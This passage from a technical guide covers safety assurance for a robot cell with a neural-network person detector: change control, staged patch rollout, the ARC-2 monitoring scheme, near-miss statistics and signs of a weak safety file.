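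**Agree on categories of change in advance.** The US Food and Drug Administration allows makers of medical devices to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass. Changes within an approved plan need no new application. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, suggest a similar envelope of approved changes for robots. The cell's plan could look like this:

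| Change | Example | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that can reach the stop function | A new log viewer on a separate computer | Check the separation, then install |
| Same network, patched software around it | The video decoder | Replay recordings, measure delays, repeat the stopping test |
| Retrained network, same task | More images of new overalls | New staged entries and new attack tests |
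| New task or equipment | A faster robot, another camera | New hazard and threat analyses, new assessment |

Developers under time pressure will be tempted to put a change in a lighter category than they should. Someone outside the development team should therefore choose the category.

**After a change, testers should repeat the tests for the claims it affects.** The decoder patch leaves the network's parameters alone, so testers can replay the compressed video of all 3,000 staged entries through the old and new software. At five seconds per entry, this takes just over four hours. If every stop signal comes at the same image as before and no later in time, the original result still supports the claim. Replaying the recordings does not work after retraining, because the developers know them by then.

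**The builder should release the patch in stages and prepare a way to undo it.** The builder might first install it in 10 of 1,000 cells for a week, which gives 16,800 entries. If the network misses nobody whom the scanners detect, the builder can be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 1 in 5,600 people of the kind the scanners can detect. A week is far too short to test the claim about hidden workers, because only 0.17 such cases are expected in 16,800 entries. A staged release is good at revealing crashes and false stops, but it cannot replace tests of rare dangerous situations.

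Going back to the old version also brings back the old security flaw. An attacker could force this by installing an old package whose signature is still valid. The cell should accept only one named earlier version and stay off the network while running that version.

If attackers are already active, the first step is to disconnect the cells, which takes minutes. The builder can then patch them, run them slowly enough that they don't need the network, and return them to normal speed after the tests. The factory loses some production but does not have to choose between an open security hole and an untested stop function.

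### The ARC-2 proposal

Eide and Holt, of the company Wybe Labs, published a more ambitious scheme in November 2026. ARC-2 replaces the question "was this robot certified?" with a continuous measurement of how far it has moved from its certified state:

Δ(*t*) = d(S(*t*), B)

S(*t*) is the observed state at time *t*, and B is the region of states that the certification covers. The distance Δ is zero while the robot stays inside this region. Nobody can measure it directly as a single number, so operators monitor several indicators of four kinds of deviation:

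| Deviation | Example in the robot cell | Response in ARC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The parameter file has a different hash | Restrict, re-evaluate, suspend or revoke |
| Abilities | The network recognises fewer people in a standard test | The same |
| Operation | The arm takes longer to stop | The same |
| Surroundings | More workers kneel | Recertify, or revise the operating domain |

The last row is the most original part because it covers how a certificate can become invalid without any change to the machine. But Eide and Holt want gradual changes in the surroundings to trigger only a review, without restricting the robot. That would be dangerous in the cell. If workers start to kneel more often, the system immediately fails to detect more of them, so the robot should slow down while somebody reviews the case.

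ARC-2 has four layers of triggers. After a collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the operating domain, the robot immediately enters a safe state. A severe loss of one ability, such as recognising people, leads to restrictions on the robot and requires a new evaluation. If several subsystems get worse together, and the deviation is both large and fast, the operator withdraws permission in stages. A weighted overall score triggers only minor responses, such as closer monitoring, because it will often raise false alarms.

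A system does not always have to stop at once when its permission is withdrawn. A robot that is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair could injure the patient by freezing halfway. Under ARC-2, it would slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and call a qualified person, then make a controlled stop if nobody came in time. The robot cell rarely needs these steps because it is already safe when it stands still.

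To regain permission, a robot first works while a person confirms every consequential action, then completes a supervised trial and an audit. If the operator revoked its permission completely, it also needs full recertification. Eide and Holt argue that operators would hide problems if they expected every suspension to be permanent. They would let restrictions take effect automatically but require human review before a robot gets more freedom, even if its results have improved.

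Eide and Holt did not test any of this on real or simulated data and report no false alarm rates, which they call the paper's most important gap. They set no thresholds and leave open how to combine such different measurements into one distance. They also do not settle whether the mechanism that withdraws permission is a safety function that needs a SIL. A builder can use ARC-2 as a list of what to monitor and what to decide in advance, but citing it adds no evidence to a safety case.

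### Monitoring after release

A builder who monitors the cells has to look for gradual drift, near misses and new methods of attack. *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (TÜV Saarland Solutions, 2025) already includes monitoring among its criteria, and the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

The most useful *near miss* in the robot cell is one where a person enters and the scanner stops the robot, but the network misses the person. Nobody is hurt, but one of the two protections has failed. If the network misses 1 in 10,000 people, a cell with 7,200 entries a month should average about 0.7 of these near misses a month. Five or more in a month would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 months. But a manufacturer with 1,000 cells should expect nearly one such cell every month even if nothing is wrong, so five near misses justify examining that cell, not withdrawing approval from all of them.

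Totals across the fleet reveal smaller changes. Together, the 1,000 cells should have about 720 near misses a month. If the entries are independent, chance alone would rarely raise the total above 800, so a total of 900 would point to a common cause, such as new overalls or a faulty update.

New attack methods do not appear in these statistics until somebody uses them. The builder therefore needs a named person to follow research on attacks against person detectors, and a deadline for trying relevant attacks on the cell. Staff also need an easy, blame-free way to report odd events, including unexplained stops like the first one at the Saudi refinery. Some incidents must be reported to the authorities within legal deadlines.

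After every confirmed failure, the builder should add the situation to the tests for later versions, as Eide and Holt also require. The safety case should state in advance who may withdraw approval and when:

| Event | Immediate response | Before normal operation resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A person enters and the robot does not stop | Stop every cell with the same version | Find the cause, correct it, test again |
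| A signature check fails | Stop the cell, treat it as an attack | Investigate, reinstall, change the keys if necessary |
| A published jacket pattern defeats the network | Keep people out of areas that only the network monitors | Add a scanner, or remove the claim about the network |
| More people kneel than the case assumes | Reduce the speed | Recalculate, and test more if necessary |

Attackers may also target the monitoring. They can hide a weakness by deleting records of near misses, or stop a whole fleet by inventing them. The records therefore need signatures. Unless a person is in immediate danger, an engineer should compare a few records with the video before anyone shuts down 1,000 cells.

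### Recognising a weak file

An assessor can find many weaknesses by comparing dates and version numbers. Suppose the developers have retrained the network 20 times and tested every version on the same 3,000 recorded entries. After each miss, they collected similar images and trained again. When version 20 finally makes no errors, the result shows that they have corrected the known cases, but it no longer supports the claim that the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 other people. If the hash of the test set is the same in all 20 reports, the assessor should ask for 300 new entries with people whom the developers have never filmed. A network that misses 1 in 1,000 people would miss three or more of these 300 in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests.

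A threat analysis that is older than the model is just as suspect. Even an excellent analysis from March won't cover a backdoor from the new supplier if the builder switched to a pretrained network in September.

Other warning signs need a closer look:

- **The file contains no failed tests and no open doubts.** Real projects have both, so somebody has probably removed them or never looked for them.
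- **Two results depend on the same data.** As *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes, diverse evidence need not provide independent support. A staged test and a replay of its recordings are one sample of people, not two.
- **The certificate covers less than the claim.** A certificate for the scanner is no evidence about the network, and one for the company's management system is no evidence about either.
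- **All the documents date from the week before the audit.** The developers probably wrote the argument to fit the finished machine.

The assessor should also visit the cell and read the hash of the installed parameter file. If it does not match the one in the test report, the remaining test results may come from a different network, and the assessment should stop until the builder can explain the difference.
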